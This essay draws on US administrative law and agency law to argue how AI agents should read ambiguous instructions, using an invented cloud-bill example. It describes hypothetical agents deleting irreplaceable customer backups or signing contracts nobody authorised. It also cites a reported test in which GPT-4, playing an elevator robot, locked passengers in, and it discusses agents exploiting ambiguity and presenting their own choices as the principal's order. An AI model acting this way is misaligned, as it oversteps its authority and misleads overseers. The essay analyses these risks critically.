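# How much latitude an AI agent should take with ambiguous instructions: lessons from the law of government agencies

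## Open-ended instructions and the law of government agencies

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or spending money. Its principal is the person or body that instructs it and on whose behalf it acts. Instructions seldom cover everything that comes up during a task, so the agent needs some latitude, meaning a range of actions it may choose from without asking again. How wide that range should be is a new question for AI agents, but it has long been asked about government agencies, the public bodies that draw their powers from statutes. American courts have argued for more than eighty years over what an agency may do when its statute leaves a point open.

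In an invented example, a manager at a software company tells an AI agent with administrator access to the company's cloud account, "Get our cloud bill down by Friday." The agent finds four ways to do it. It could delete temporary files, which nobody would miss. It could shut down machines that look idle, though one of them may run a job at the end of each quarter. It could sign a three-year purchase commitment for a lower hourly rate. Or it could delete old customer backups, which take up the most storage in the account. Signing the commitment and deleting the backups are large actions, meaning actions whose cost, irreversibility, novelty or effect on others is great relative to the task. The commitment would bind the company long after Friday, and nobody could restore the deleted backups.

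### Why instructions run out

A longer message from the manager would have helped, but no message could have covered every case. Economists call an agreement that leaves some cases unsettled an incomplete contract. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this idea to AI. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that contracts between people are usually incomplete, and perhaps have to be, but work anyway because culture and law supply the missing terms. A new employee who received the manager's message would probably leave the customer backups alone even though it didn't forbid touching them, and an AI agent needs some source of the same restraint.

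*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models. A complete contract with a model would need a reward function r(x, y) that correctly scores every output y the model might give to every input x, in every possible state of the world. Nobody can list all those situations in advance, and designers struggle to turn human values into a number even for the ones they foresee.

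Some instructions are deliberately incomplete. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, approaches the problem through private agency law, the common law on people who act for others, such as clerks, brokers and holders of a power of attorney. Kolt's example is a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user has not specified the platform, the customers or the means of marketing, and an agent would be of little use if the user had to work all that out first. A principal may also expect the agent to know more when it acts than the principal knows when giving the instruction. The manager is in roughly this position, and may not know what is in the cloud account. Legislators also have reasons to use loose wording. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points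 out that it lets drafters who disagree vote for the same text, each with a preferred meaning in mind, and leaves room for circumstances to change.

An instruction can leave a point open by being ambiguous, which means it has more than one plausible reading. For example, "our cloud bill" may mean this month's invoice or the company's rate of spending, and a three-year commitment with a large upfront payment would raise the invoice while lowering the rate. An instruction can also have a gap, which is a matter it doesn't address. The manager's message contains nothing about customer backups or signing contracts.

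Hasen (2000), in *The Ambiguous Basis of Judicial Deference to Administrative Rules*, draws this distinction between ambiguities and gaps in statutes and argues that it matters a good deal. An ambiguity arises when Congress tried to settle a point but failed to do so clearly, so whoever resolves it is interpreting. A gap has no words to interpret, and filling it is closer to making law, which requires a grant of power. Hasen does not discuss AI, but the distinction carries over well. If the manager's words are ambiguous, the manager probably meant something by them, and earlier messages or the company's budget may show what. If there is a gap, the manager may have had nothing in mind, in which case looking for more evidence won't help. The agent then has to ask whether the choice is its to make. The two can be hard to tell apart. Hasen counts some undefined terms as gaps even though the statute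 contains the word, and "down", with no figure attached, could be either an ambiguity or a gap.

Some instructions are worded clearly enough but still lead to the wrong action. Deleting the backups would satisfy every word of the message, since it would lower the bill before Friday. It would also damage the business that the manager was presumably saving money for. For extreme cases of this, American courts have the absurdity doctrine, which He and colleagues describe. It lets a court disregard or modify a provision when applying it would produce a result that no reasonable person could endorse. The doctrine would not obviously help here, because companies do sometimes clear out old backups, and a reasonable person could endorse that at another company, or at this one in another year.

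### Congress, government agency and court

In the United States, Congress passes a statute that gives a government agency a task and the powers to carry it out. The agency has no other powers, so it must interpret the statute before it acts. Barczewski (2023) explains in *Chevron Deference* that every rule, licence or penalty it issues rests on some interpretation, whether or not the agency states it. Someone who objects to an action may sue, and under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal court must set the action aside if it exceeds the agency's statutory authority.

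A dispute about air pollution illustrates all three. Amendments to the Clean Air Act in 1977 required certain states to run permit programmes for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution. Congress did not specify whether a source was a single piece of equipment or a whole plant. In 1981 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose the whole plant, which allowed a factory to add a polluting unit as long as its total emissions did not rise. An environmental group sued, and in 1984 the Supreme Court upheld the EPA's definition in *Chevron U.S.A. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*.

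The long quarrel has been over whose reading should win when the agency and the court disagree. Its main dates are these:

- 1944: The U.S. Supreme Court's *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944) concerned men at a Texas packing plant who wanted overtime pay for nights spent on call in the company fire hall. The Court held that the responsible official's view of the statute does not bind judges but deserves weight according to its thoroughness, reasoning and consistency.
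- 1984: *Chevron* gave its name to Chevron deference, the rule that courts accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administers. The Court presumed that Congress, by leaving the point open, had left it to the agency.
- 2022: In *West Virginia v. EPA* a Supreme Court majority first used the name "major questions doctrine" for an idea already present in earlier cases: a government agency that claims a power of great economic or political significance must show clear authorisation from Congress. The doctrine still divides the justices, and in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) only three of the six who ruled against the President's tariffs relied on it.
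- 2024: *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) overruled *Chevron*. A court must now use its own judgment to find the best reading, the single reading it considers most faithful to the statute, though it may still give the agency's view the kind of weight that *Skidmore* allows.

### The same arrangement with one place empty

The nearest published comparison between government agencies and AI systems is in Caputo (2025), *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* Agencies and AI systems can both know more than the people who oversee them, and both can drift from the purpose they were set up to serve. But Caputo asks whether companies and regulators should let AI systems make decisions about governing AI, such as where to set a risk threshold. Caputo also grants that administrative law, the law of government agencies, fits many of the problems of AI governance badly, and does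 not apply the comparison to instructions like a manager's one-line message.

| | Law of government agencies | The cloud bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the instruction | Congress, in a statute | The manager, in one line |
| Who acts on it | A government agency | The AI agent |
| Who can make it clearer | Congress, by passing another statute | The manager, by answering a message |
| Who reviews the reading | A federal court, if someone sues | Nobody in a comparable position |

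The manager can object on Monday, but the manager wrote the instruction and has a stake in the result, so this falls short of review by an independent judge. The manager also cannot undo the deletion.

He and colleagues find the same gap in the written principles that developers use to train models. They note that the legal system has appeals, binding precedent and settled rules of interpretation for ambiguous statutes, while developers have nothing comparable for ambiguous training principles. As an illustration, they asked GPT-4, now an old model, to play an elevator robot bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. A previous passenger had mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple insisted on going down to the lobby, the model decided to shut the doors and keep them inside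 for their own safety, and it released them only after the researchers told it that some time had passed. One conversation doesn't show how often models behave like this, and current ones may well do better. It does show that a model can start from a defensible reading of a rule and quickly end up locking people in an elevator when nobody else has to approve its interpretation.

Lawsuits are expensive, however, and many government decisions never reach a judge. Hasen cites a 1983 estimate that fewer than one in a hundred Social Security cases eligible for court review received it. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) notes that where nobody challenges a government agency's reading in court, the agency will probably be the statute's first and only interpreter. An AI agent working on a cloud account looks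 much more like that unchallenged agency than like the EPA before the Supreme Court.

### What a reviewer should accept and what an agent should do

These doctrines are rules for judges, so borrowing from them to guide AI agents can mislead. As the Congressional Research Service points out, neither *Chevron* nor *Loper Bright* applies directly to government agencies; both concern what a court should do once an agency has settled on a reading. *Chevron* required judges to accept any reasonable reading, but it doesn't follow that the agency was right to pick whichever reasonable reading it liked. The AI agent with the cloud account is in the agency's position. It needs to decide what to do, and a rule about what someone should forgive afterwards doesn't settle that.

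Saiger (2016), in *Agencies' Obligation to Interpret the Statute*, made this point about government agencies while *Chevron* was still law. Saiger argues that a court that defers gives the agency both the job of declaring what the law is and the duty that goes with it. A judge with the last word may not knowingly adopt a second-best reading because its results are more attractive, so neither may an agency with that power. A deferring judge must therefore sometimes uphold a reading that a conscientious agency should have rejected. Most officials and scholars, on Saiger's account, instead took deference as permission to choose whichever reading best served the agency's preferred policy, provided it would survive in court. Saiger admits that *Chevron* itself can support either view, since the opinion describes the agency's work both as interpretation and as a choice of policy.

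The rule judges apply does seem to affect how agencies behave. In a 2014 survey of officials who draft regulations, reported by the Congressional Research Service, about 43% agreed or strongly agreed that their agencies would interpret statutes more aggressively if they expected *Chevron* deference, and another 40% somewhat agreed. The survey recorded officials' impressions of their own agencies and did not measure the rules they wrote, but the results fit the recollection of E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the EPA. He recalls that the agency's lawyers looked for a statute's one best meaning before *Chevron*, but afterwards described the range of permissible meanings and let policy staff choose among them.

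An AI agent could work in either of Elliott's two ways. It could list every reading of "get our cloud bill down" that it could defend on Monday and choose the one that saves the most, which might well lead it to the three-year commitment. Or it could try to work out what this manager most likely wanted. Saiger's argument favours the second approach, and it seems to apply with some force to an agent whose reading nobody will review, because such an agent has the last word in practice, whether or not anyone meant to give it that. Holding an agent to the best reading does not by itself make its latitude narrow, because sometimes the best reading of an open-ended instruction is that the principal has handed over the choice and would be content with any sensible result. Similarly, under *Loper Bright*, a court may conclude that the best reading of a statute gives the agency discretion.

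These doctrines suggest four positions if they are turned into rules for the agent itself, a step the courts never took. The first lets the agent fill gaps with any reasonable reading. The second requires it to ask the principal about unclear points before acting. The third, a clear-statement rule, bars any large action unless the instruction clearly authorises it, even where permission is the more plausible reading. The fourth, contextual reading, treats the importance of an action as one clue among others to what the instruction means. The positions differ on what people mean by an open-ended instruction, when a question is worth asking, how well agents notice that they should ask, whether anyone can recognise a large action in time to stop it, and who checks the agent's reading.

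## The case for letting the agent fill gaps

The most permissive of the four positions lets an AI agent decide what its instructions leave open, as long as its reading is reasonable. A manager who sends one line about the cloud bill wants to stop thinking about it. Somebody has to make the choices the message left out, and the agent is already in the account, where it can see which machines are busy and what each one costs. American courts accepted roughly this argument for government agencies from 1984 until the Supreme Court abandoned it in 2024. The 1984 opinion that introduced it is still the best place to find the full argument.

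### The two steps of *Chevron*

In *Chevron U. S. A. Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court reviewed an EPA definition that counted a whole plant as one "stationary source". The definition was nicknamed the "bubble" because it treated everything on a site as though a single bubble enclosed it. The environmental group that sued wanted a stricter, two-part definition. According to Barczewski, it argued that a plant was a major source if it emitted more than 100 tons of a pollutant, and that any component that emitted that much on its own also counted as one.

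The appeals court that first heard the case found no definition in the statute and only contradictory hints in the legislative history, so it turned to the programme's purpose. It had decided in earlier cases that the bubble suited programmes for maintaining air quality but not those for improving it. This programme was meant to improve air quality, so the court struck down the EPA's definition. The reasoning was respectable, and the Supreme Court objected mainly to judges doing it. Once they had found that Congress left the point open, they should have asked whether the EPA's answer was reasonable instead of supplying their own.

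The Court set out a two-step procedure. At step one, a judge uses the ordinary tools of interpretation to ask whether Congress has "directly spoken to the precise question at issue". If Congress's intent is clear, everyone must follow it, and the government agency's view makes no difference. If the statute is silent or ambiguous, the judge asks at step two whether the agency's reading is permissible. It need not be the only permissible reading, or the one the judge would have chosen. Herz (2015), in *Chevron is Dead; Long Live Chevron*, describes this as a division of labour in which courts decide what Congress did and agencies decide what should be done in the space Congress left.

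In the cloud account example, the agent would first check whether the manager has already decided the point. If the manager sent a message last month telling it to leave the backups alone, or a written company policy requires keeping them for seven years, there is no gap to fill, however much money the deletion would save. The agent reaches step two, where it gets to choose, only if the manager's words and the surrounding evidence don't settle the question.

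Two of the Court's three reasons for leaving the choice at step two to the government agency were expertise and accountability. The regulatory scheme was technical and complex, and judges are not experts in the field. The EPA also answers to a President whom voters can remove, while federal judges have no constituency, so the Court considered the EPA better suited to balance clean air against economic growth.

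The remaining reason was a presumption that when Congress leaves a gap in a statute, it delegates the decision to the agency. Congress sometimes does this expressly, by telling a government agency to work out a provision through regulations, and courts then uphold the result unless it is arbitrary, capricious or manifestly contrary to the statute. Congress had given no such direction about the bubble, but the Supreme Court treated the open point as an implicit delegation. The Court did not claim to know why Congress had left the point open, and it did not think the reason mattered. Legislators may have wanted the EPA to strike the balance, may never have considered the question at that level of detail, or may have been unable to assemble a majority for either side and taken their chances with the agency. Barczewski notes that even some justices have called this presumption a legal fiction.

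### Which reasons fit an AI agent

The argument from accountability to voters does not apply to AI agents, because nobody elects an agent or the person who appoints it. The manager can stop using the agent, but that only makes it answerable to the manager, which is no reason to prefer its judgment to the manager's. A narrower version of the argument still applies. The Court allowed a government agency to rely on the incumbent administration's views of wise policy when it filled a gap, so the preferences that settled the matter came, at least in theory, from someone accountable. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to fill gaps using the known priorities of its manager or company, rather than any preferences of its own.

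The argument from expertise partly applies to AI agents. The agent may well know more than the manager about usage, prices and which files are temporary, but it may know much less about why the company keeps old backups, what it has promised its customers, or whether it plans to leave this cloud provider next year. The Court also gave weight to the EPA's detailed and reasoned consideration of the matter, so an agent that could have checked a machine's job schedule but didn't has a weak claim to latitude based on expertise.

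The presumption of delegation carries over best, and arguably fits a manager better than it fits Congress. A legislature of several hundred people may have no shared intention about a bubble. A single manager who writes "get our cloud bill down" without naming a method has quite plausibly left the method to the agent, and survey evidence suggests that people do read delegations broadly. Under *Chevron*, the reason for the silence didn't matter, but that rule is harder to borrow. A manager who wanted the agent to decide about the backups would send the same message as one who forgot the backups existed, but the two would react very differently to what the agent did.

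A further difference weakens all three reasons. In *Chevron*, the Court asked whether a government agency or a court should fill a gap that Congress had left. Going back to Congress was hardly practical, although the appeals court remarked that a clarifying statute would have helped. With an AI agent, the alternative decision-maker is usually the principal, who has more authority than the agent and may be able to answer within minutes. The case for latitude is therefore strongest where the principal is out of reach, or where the choices are so many and so small that answering questions about them would take longer than doing the job.

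### Noticing that there is a choice

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., added to *Chevron*'s two steps a more direct check on how the government agency had reached its reading. Before accepting a reasonable reading, the judges asked whether the agency had realised that it was choosing one. An agency that had declared the statute clear lost if the judges found the statute ambiguous, even if they would have accepted the same reading as an exercise of discretion. The check is nicknamed "*Chevron* step one-and-a-half" because it falls between the original two steps.

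Saiger gives the example of *Arizona v. Thompson* (2002). The Department of Health and Human Services had forbidden states to use a federal welfare grant for administrative costs that the welfare programme shared with Medicaid and food stamps. The department thought the statute required this, but the court thought the statute left the question open and refused to defer. The same court had written in an earlier decision that an official must exercise discretion "through the eyes of one who realizes she possesses it."

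Saiger admits that the rule looks perverse, since the department lost because it found the answer too obvious and might have won with the same answer after long deliberation. Saiger still defends the principle, arguing that courts defer because an ambiguous statute calls for expertise and a weighing of competing interests. An official who sees only one possible reading has not done that weighing, so the court has no such judgment to defer to.

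Sometimes the agency kept its answer after the check. In 2008 the Fish and Wildlife Service declined to list the polar bear as endangered, saying that the plain meaning of the word required an imminent risk of extinction. A district court found the word ambiguous and sent the question back. The Service explained why it would choose the same meaning anyway, and the court upheld it. In other cases the agency changed its answer. In 1997 the Federal Communications Commission had to apply a temporary ban on certain telephone companies buying any "alarm monitoring service entity". It read the phrase as unambiguously limited to businesses with a separate legal existence. After the appeals court ruled that the phrase was ambiguous, the Commission decided that it also covered unincorporated divisions.

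An AI agent can make the Commission's mistake. If it takes "bill" to mean the company's rate of spending and never notices that the word might mean this month's invoice, it may sign the three-year commitment without weighing the two meanings. Researchers have begun to test how reliably agents notice such ambiguities. The check also guards against shifting blame. A government agency that adopts an unpopular rule has some incentive to say that Congress left it no choice. An agent that reports "I deleted the backups because you asked for a lower bill" similarly presents its own choice among four methods as the manager's order.

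### Three theories of how to choose

An agent that has noticed the choice still has to make it. Saiger reduces the problem to a statute with two reasonable readings, A and B, either of which a deferential court would accept. The government agency thinks A is the better interpretation but would rather act on B, for legitimate reasons unrelated to interpretation. Saiger considers three theories of what the agency should do.

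The theory of deference as permission, which Saiger attributes to most officials and scholars, lets the agency adopt B. Saiger concedes that direct evidence of the view is scarce, because agencies seldom have reason to announce it. Some of the evidence comes from formal models of how agencies interpret statutes, which assume it. In one, a tax agency looks for the reading that brings in the most revenue, and an environmental agency looks for the one that most protects the environment. An AI agent that looked for the reading of "get our cloud bill down" that saved the most money would behave like the tax agency in the model.

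Under the theory of deference as abstention, the doctrine binds only judges and gives the agency no guidance. Saiger considers this an improvement, because a court's willingness to tolerate an unwise reading does not mean the agency should adopt it. But an official choosing between A and B still has no answer.

Saiger's own theory is that an agency has a duty of fidelity, which requires it to adopt A. Saiger argues that the agency has this duty partly because it has the last word. A private citizen facing an unclear legal requirement may act on whichever reading she likes best, because some authority may later correct her. An agency with the last word can't rely on later correction, so it doesn't have that freedom. Saiger also argues that because a government agency has only the powers that a statute gives it, it must decide what the statute means before considering what it would like to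 do. Saiger adds that the duty is no weaker where there is no review of any kind.

"Best" here means best by the interpreter's own honest standards. Saiger does not require officials to favour a statute's text over its purpose, or the reverse. One objection is that this makes the duty empty, because an agency that reads its statute by its purpose, and sincerely wants to serve that purpose, will always find that its favourite policy is also its best interpretation. Saiger accepts that the two often match, especially under vague mandates to act "in the public interest", but points out that officials also have preferences that don't come from the statute. For example, a President may want a rule to favour a region in economic distress when nothing in the statute concerns that region.

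AI agents could have outside preferences too, though Saiger does not discuss them. An agent's training may have rewarded large, measurable results, or its developer may profit when customers sign long contracts. Neither has anything to do with what the manager meant. Under the duty of fidelity, the agent would have to disregard both, but it could still pursue the instruction's purpose with some energy.

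Saiger's argument depends on the agency's reading being final, so it has less force where someone else will decide the question afresh. A government agency that expects a court to review its reading without deference may adopt the reading it thinks the court will reach. This distinction matters less for an AI agent, because the person most likely to review its work is the manager who wrote the instruction. Predicting the manager's answer is therefore nearly the same as looking for the most faithful reading.

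### The cloud bill, read faithfully

Under the two refinements, the agent would state the ambiguity, choose the most faithful reading, and record the choice. It would first write down that "bill" has two meanings, that the figure is missing, and that the instructions don't mention contracts or backups.

The agent would then look for evidence of what the manager wanted. The Friday deadline suggests the manager wants savings that show up soon, which counts against a commitment with a large upfront payment. The words "our cloud bill" suggest concern about waste in the current account, and nothing suggests that the manager wants to change how the company stores its customers' data. The most faithful reading is probably something like "stop paying for things we don't need". The agent would delete the temporary files, check the job schedules before shutting down any idle machine, and leave the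 commitment and the backups alone. The commitment might produce a more impressive total in the agent's report, but that is a reason for preferring reading B.

Suppose the manager had spent the previous week comparing the prices of three-year commitments and complaining about the hourly rate. The same procedure might then support signing one, even though the message never mentioned contracts. The case for latitude differs from a rule that demands explicit permission because it allows the agent to act on its best understanding of the instruction, including on a point the instruction leaves open.

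The record could be three or four sentences long. It would list the readings the agent considered, the one it chose and why, what it did, and which savings it found but left alone. It would also help the agent interpret similar instructions later. In Saiger's view, a government agency should drop an earlier reading that now seems entirely wrong, but may keep one that seems slightly off, because people value consistency. If in March the agent took "bill" to mean the rate of spending and the manager was content, that is a fair reason to read it the same way in April.

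### An agent that gains from ambiguity

The main objection is that whoever gains from ambiguity will find it everywhere. Under *Chevron*, a government agency had a choice only when a statute was ambiguous, so it had an interest in finding statutes ambiguous. Sunstein (2019), in *Chevron As Law*, recalls making a version of this objection more than thirty years earlier, when he wrote that "Those limited by a provision should not determine the nature of the limitation." Sunstein later came to dislike that passage, though somewhat less by 2019.

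There is some evidence that the incentive worked. The former EPA general counsel E. Donald Elliott, whom Saiger quotes, thought that *Chevron* had made the EPA and other agencies "more adventurous" in reading statutes. Step one-and-a-half may have added to the problem by encouraging agencies to routinely declare statutes ambiguous, even when they doubted that any other reading was viable. Justices Scalia and Thomas had a related worry about a separate doctrine, under which courts deferred to an agency's reading of its own regulations. An agency that expected such deference could write vague regulations to give itself more latitude later. An AI agent that drafts a plan for its manager's approval and then carries it out could do the same by leaving the plan vague.

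The objection applies to an AI agent even if the agent doesn't want power. If training rewards an agent for finishing tasks, it will tend to favor readings of its instructions that let it finish over ones that make it stop. For example, if an agent finds that most of the available savings are in backups, it would be convenient for it to conclude that the message is unclear about backups.

Defenders of *Chevron* reply that its two steps exist to prevent this. At step one, judges decide for themselves whether a statute is ambiguous and must reject any reading contrary to Congress's clear intent. At step two, they reject unreasonable readings. Sunstein argues that courts should keep *Chevron* and meet the critics' concerns by applying both limits firmly, with full judicial independence at step one. Judges seem never to have deferred as much as the critics feared. Herz cites a survey of 1,014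 Supreme Court cases which found that the Court invoked *Chevron* in only about a third of the cases where it should have applied. Herz also says that government agencies rarely lose at step two, so most of the restraint must have come from step one or from courts declining to use the doctrine.

The reply is a good one for government agencies, but it depends on a judge applying step one. The AI agent in the cloud account has to apply that step itself, and it gains latitude if it finds the instruction ambiguous. Saiger sees the same weakness in the duty of fidelity, which nobody can police and which officials can evade without quite realising it, because they can persuade themselves as easily as anyone that what they want is right. Saiger answers that the legal system already trusts judges to interpret in good faith, mostly with good reason, and can ask the same of agencies. Whether anyone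 should extend that trust to a particular AI agent depends on how it behaves.

Even an agent working alone can take some precautions. Saiger holds that interpretation must come first in the order of reasoning but need not come first in time. For an AI agent, it may be worth putting interpretation first in time too, because it takes little effort to write down what an instruction most likely means before calculating what each option would save. This won't catch every ambiguity, since some appear only during the work. An agent would have no reason to ask whether "bill" means the invoice or the rate until it found an option that lowered one and raised the other. The written record still helps in such cases, as long as the manager can reverse the agent's action, such as shutting down a machine.

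## The case for sending unclear points back

A written record shows the manager what the agent decided only after the agent has decided it. Supporters of narrow latitude think the agent should ask first. When an instruction has two plausible readings, the person who gave it usually meant one of them, and the agent's doubt about which is no reason to let it choose. This argument comes partly from the decision that ended Chevron deference and partly from private agency law, which has dealt with unclear instructions between people for centuries.

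### Who pays for the observer

*Loper Bright* concerned a rule for Atlantic herring boats. A federal statute lets the National Marine Fisheries Service require fishing boats to carry observers, who collect data for conservation. Congress named three groups that must pay for their observers, including foreign vessels and boats in the North Pacific, and capped the fees for two of the three. It made no such provision for Atlantic herring boats. The Service once paid for observers on those boats, but in 2020 it approved a rule that would sometimes require the owners to hire their own. The Service estimated that this could cost an owner up to $710 a day and reduce annual returns by up to a fifth.

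Judges disagreed about how to read the gap. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., found the statute not "wholly unambiguous" and deferred to the Service. A dissenting judge inferred from the three express provisions that Congress had withheld the power everywhere else. In a parallel case, another appeals court relied on a general norm that businesses pay to comply with regulations.

The U.S. Supreme Court never decided who was right about the herring boats. It had agreed to consider only whether to keep *Chevron*, and after overruling *Chevron*, it sent both cases back to the lower courts.

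### Doubt is not a grant of power

The decision rested on the Administrative Procedure Act, which directs the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law", but its reasoning about ambiguity is more useful for AI agents. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority of the U.S. Supreme Court, rejected *Chevron*'s presumption of delegation because a presumption is useful only if it comes close to the truth, and this one did not. *Chevron* had acknowledged that Congress might have overlooked the question or failed to agree on an answer, and neither shows that Congress wanted the agency to decide instead of a court. Many ambiguities, perhaps most, may be accidents. Roberts quoted a 1989 article in which Sunstein, who later defended *Chevron*, wrote that "[a]n ambiguity is simply not a delegation of law-interpreting power."

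Roberts also pointed out that when two companies disagree about an ambiguous statute and no government agency is involved, the judge uses every available tool to find the best reading, rather than settling for a permissible one. He saw no reason why an agency's presence should change what the words mean, and he argued that agencies have no special skill in resolving ambiguities. He thought deference was perhaps least appropriate when the ambiguity concerned the agency's own power. This applies directly to the cloud account, because whether "get our cloud bill down" covers signing contracts is a question about how much authority the agent has.

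The Court also complained that nobody had worked out how unclear a statute had to be before *Chevron* applied, and that one judge might see ambiguity everywhere while another never found any. A rule that an agent must ask whenever its instructions are unclear has the same problem, because a cautious agent would set the threshold differently from a confident one. *Loper Bright* avoids the problem by having judges look for the best reading in every case, but *Chevron's Legacy* (2025), an essay in the *Harvard Law Review Forum*, predicts that they will disagree about which reading is best.

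### What the agent's own view is worth

A government agency no longer has the last word on what a statute means, but under *Skidmore* its view may still have "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". The U.S. Supreme Court thought such a view especially useful if the agency formed it around the time Congress passed the statute and has kept to it since, or if the view rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

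This is a good model for how an AI agent should ask a question. Proposing a reading and giving the evidence for it is better than asking "What did you mean by 'bill'?", which leaves all the work to the manager. The agent might report that the three-year commitment would raise this month's invoice but lower the monthly cost from January. It could then say that it takes the message to be about the invoice and so plans not to sign. The manager can then rely on the agent's figures and still overrule its reading.

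Congress can also grant discretion openly, for instance by using flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The court then determines the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency's decision was reasoned and fell within them. *Chevron's Legacy* points out that a statute may delegate this authority without doing so in the clearest terms. A manager can likewise grant an agent discretion. The instruction "Make any reasonable change that we can undo" would give the agent wide latitude over idle machines and none over the backups. Narrow latitude is therefore only a default, which a manager can change in one sentence.

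### The questions that stay with the agent

Even without such a sentence, some questions should stay with whoever does the work. Bressman (2024), in *The Ordinary Questions Doctrine*, tries to identify them for government agencies. Most agency decisions are routine and mix law with policy. For example, after Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco products, the FDA had to decide when a new product was "substantially equivalent" to one it already regulated. The phrase comes from the statute, but the answer depends on scientific studies. If every question involving a statutory phrase were a question of law, judges would have to make decisions like this.

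Bressman argues that courts should hesitate to treat a question as one of law if answering it would mean second-guessing any of four things:

- the agency's data and methods of analysis
- facts it has learned from administering the statute
- the discretionary factors it considered relevant
- its choice among policy options

On this view, the FDA should decide whether a nasal spray for opioid overdoses is "safe" and "effective" enough to sell over the counter, because the answer depends on the agency's scientific assessment and tolerance for risk. Bressman contrasts this with a hypothetical workers' compensation statute that refers to "employees and independent contractors" in several provisions but omits contractors from one for no apparent reason. A court can decide whether that provision covers contractors. Bressman admits that it takes judgment to tell which questions belong to the agency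 and which to a court, since a court that works hard enough can find a single best meaning for almost any statutory term.

This is a proposal to judges, and they may not adopt it. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026) describes how the Supreme Court used *Loper Bright* in its next term to stress independent review and the traditional rules of interpretation. Mulvey was one of the fishing companies' lawyers, so he is likely to view the decision favorably.

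Bressman's division works well for the cloud account, though Bressman doesn't discuss AI. The agent can decide how many weeks of usage data to examine, which machines count as idle and what to delete first. Other questions are about what the manager meant, such as whether "bill" means the invoice or the rate of spending, and whether the instruction covers contracts at all. In a job like this, the agent would probably face dozens of questions about usage and only two or three about meaning.

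### Why *Loper Bright* is only half the argument

*Loper Bright* gave judges, rather than government agencies, the final say on what an unclear statute means. The Court observed that Congress can revise a statute if it dislikes how judges have read it, but did not tell anyone to send an unclear statute back to Congress. The cloud account has no judge, so an agent that followed *Loper Bright* alone would look for the best reading by itself, much as Saiger wanted government agencies to do, and would not ask the manager.

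Roberts also took the view that Congress fixes a statute's meaning at enactment, regardless of what current members would prefer. An agent, by contrast, needs to know what its manager wants now, and it can ask. Suppose the manager writes on Monday and learns on Wednesday that the company is leaving its cloud provider. If the agent signs a three-year commitment with that provider on Thursday, because that was the best reading of Monday's message, the company is bound to a provider it had decided to leave.

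### Actual authority

Private agency law is built around what the principal wants. The standard summary of the American rules is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), from the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Its central idea is actual authority. An agent has actual authority to do something if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the agent to do it. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority*, a teaching text, advises students to check both that the belief is reasonable and that it rests on the principal's own words or conduct. An agent does not meet the second condition if it is only convinced that its plan would be good for the principal.

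Section 2.02 of the Restatement extends actual authority to acts implied by the principal's words or "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Here too, the test is what the agent reasonably understands when deciding how to act. Open Casebook gives the example of a car owner who asks someone to repair the brakes. The owner hardly needs to authorise the use of a particular socket wrench, while opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology is at the other extreme. Ordering the necessary parts is somewhere in between.

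Implied authority can reach quite far. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites a 1999 case about an agent authorized to recruit and hire workers for a remote chicken-processing plant. A federal court in Texas held that this authority included arranging the workers' housing and transport. Courts in older cases read powers of attorney much more strictly, but the modern test depends on what the agent reasonably understood.

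Private agency law lets an agent go beyond its literal instructions, but it still supports narrow latitude because doubt reduces the agent's authority. Under *Chevron*, by contrast, doubt about a statute gave the government agency a choice it would not otherwise have had. Under the Restatement, an agent has actual authority for an act only if it reasonably believes that the principal has consented to it. An agent that sees two readings and can't tell which one the manager intended doesn't have that belief about an action that only one of them supports. The main worry about letting agents fill gaps was that they would gain by finding ambiguity, and under this rule they don't. An agent could still gain by overlooking ambiguity, since it doesn't have to stop if it feels sure of its reading.

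### Reading instructions loyally

Kolt relies heavily on Deborah DeMott's work on how agents should interpret instructions. DeMott, a law professor, served as the Restatement's Reporter, or lead drafter. In her account, the agent's duty of loyalty guides its interpretation, so an agent may not exploit a gap or an arguable ambiguity for its own benefit or a third party's unless the principal consents.

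Desai and Riedl give the example of a user who tells an AI agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. Because the company behind the agent has a deal with one seller, the agent buys from that seller for $350, even though another seller offers the identical model for $300. The purchase fully complies with the instruction, but the user pays $50 more than necessary.

DeMott accepts that a principal may leave a point open on purpose. But according to the Restatement's comments, an agent may also depart from its instructions simply because it reads them from a different perspective. An engineer might take "bill" to mean the rate of spending, while an accountant might take it to mean the invoice, and neither might notice the other reading.

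Kolt reports that an agent must sometimes seek clarification, and the definition of actual authority suggests when. If an agent can't reasonably conclude that the principal wants an action, and the principal could settle the matter by answering, the agent should ask before acting. It doesn't need to ask about the temporary files, because any manager who wants a lower bill would want them gone. It should ask about the backups, and also about the three-year commitment unless the manager has already shown an interest in one.

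When an agent sends a question back, the Restatement also requires it to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that it knows the principal would want. Asking "May I clear out old storage?" would not be enough if the agent knew that the storage contained the only copies of customer data. Kolt points out that this duty is hard to apply to AI agents, because researchers can't yet reliably establish what such a system "knows".

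### Training the agent or limiting its tools

The Restatement classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, at least "at present", and neither Kolt nor Desai and Riedl claim that an AI agent is an agent in the legal sense. Kolt uses private agency law as an "analytic lens" to describe the problems. Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, use it as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, then look for ways to build software that satisfies it.

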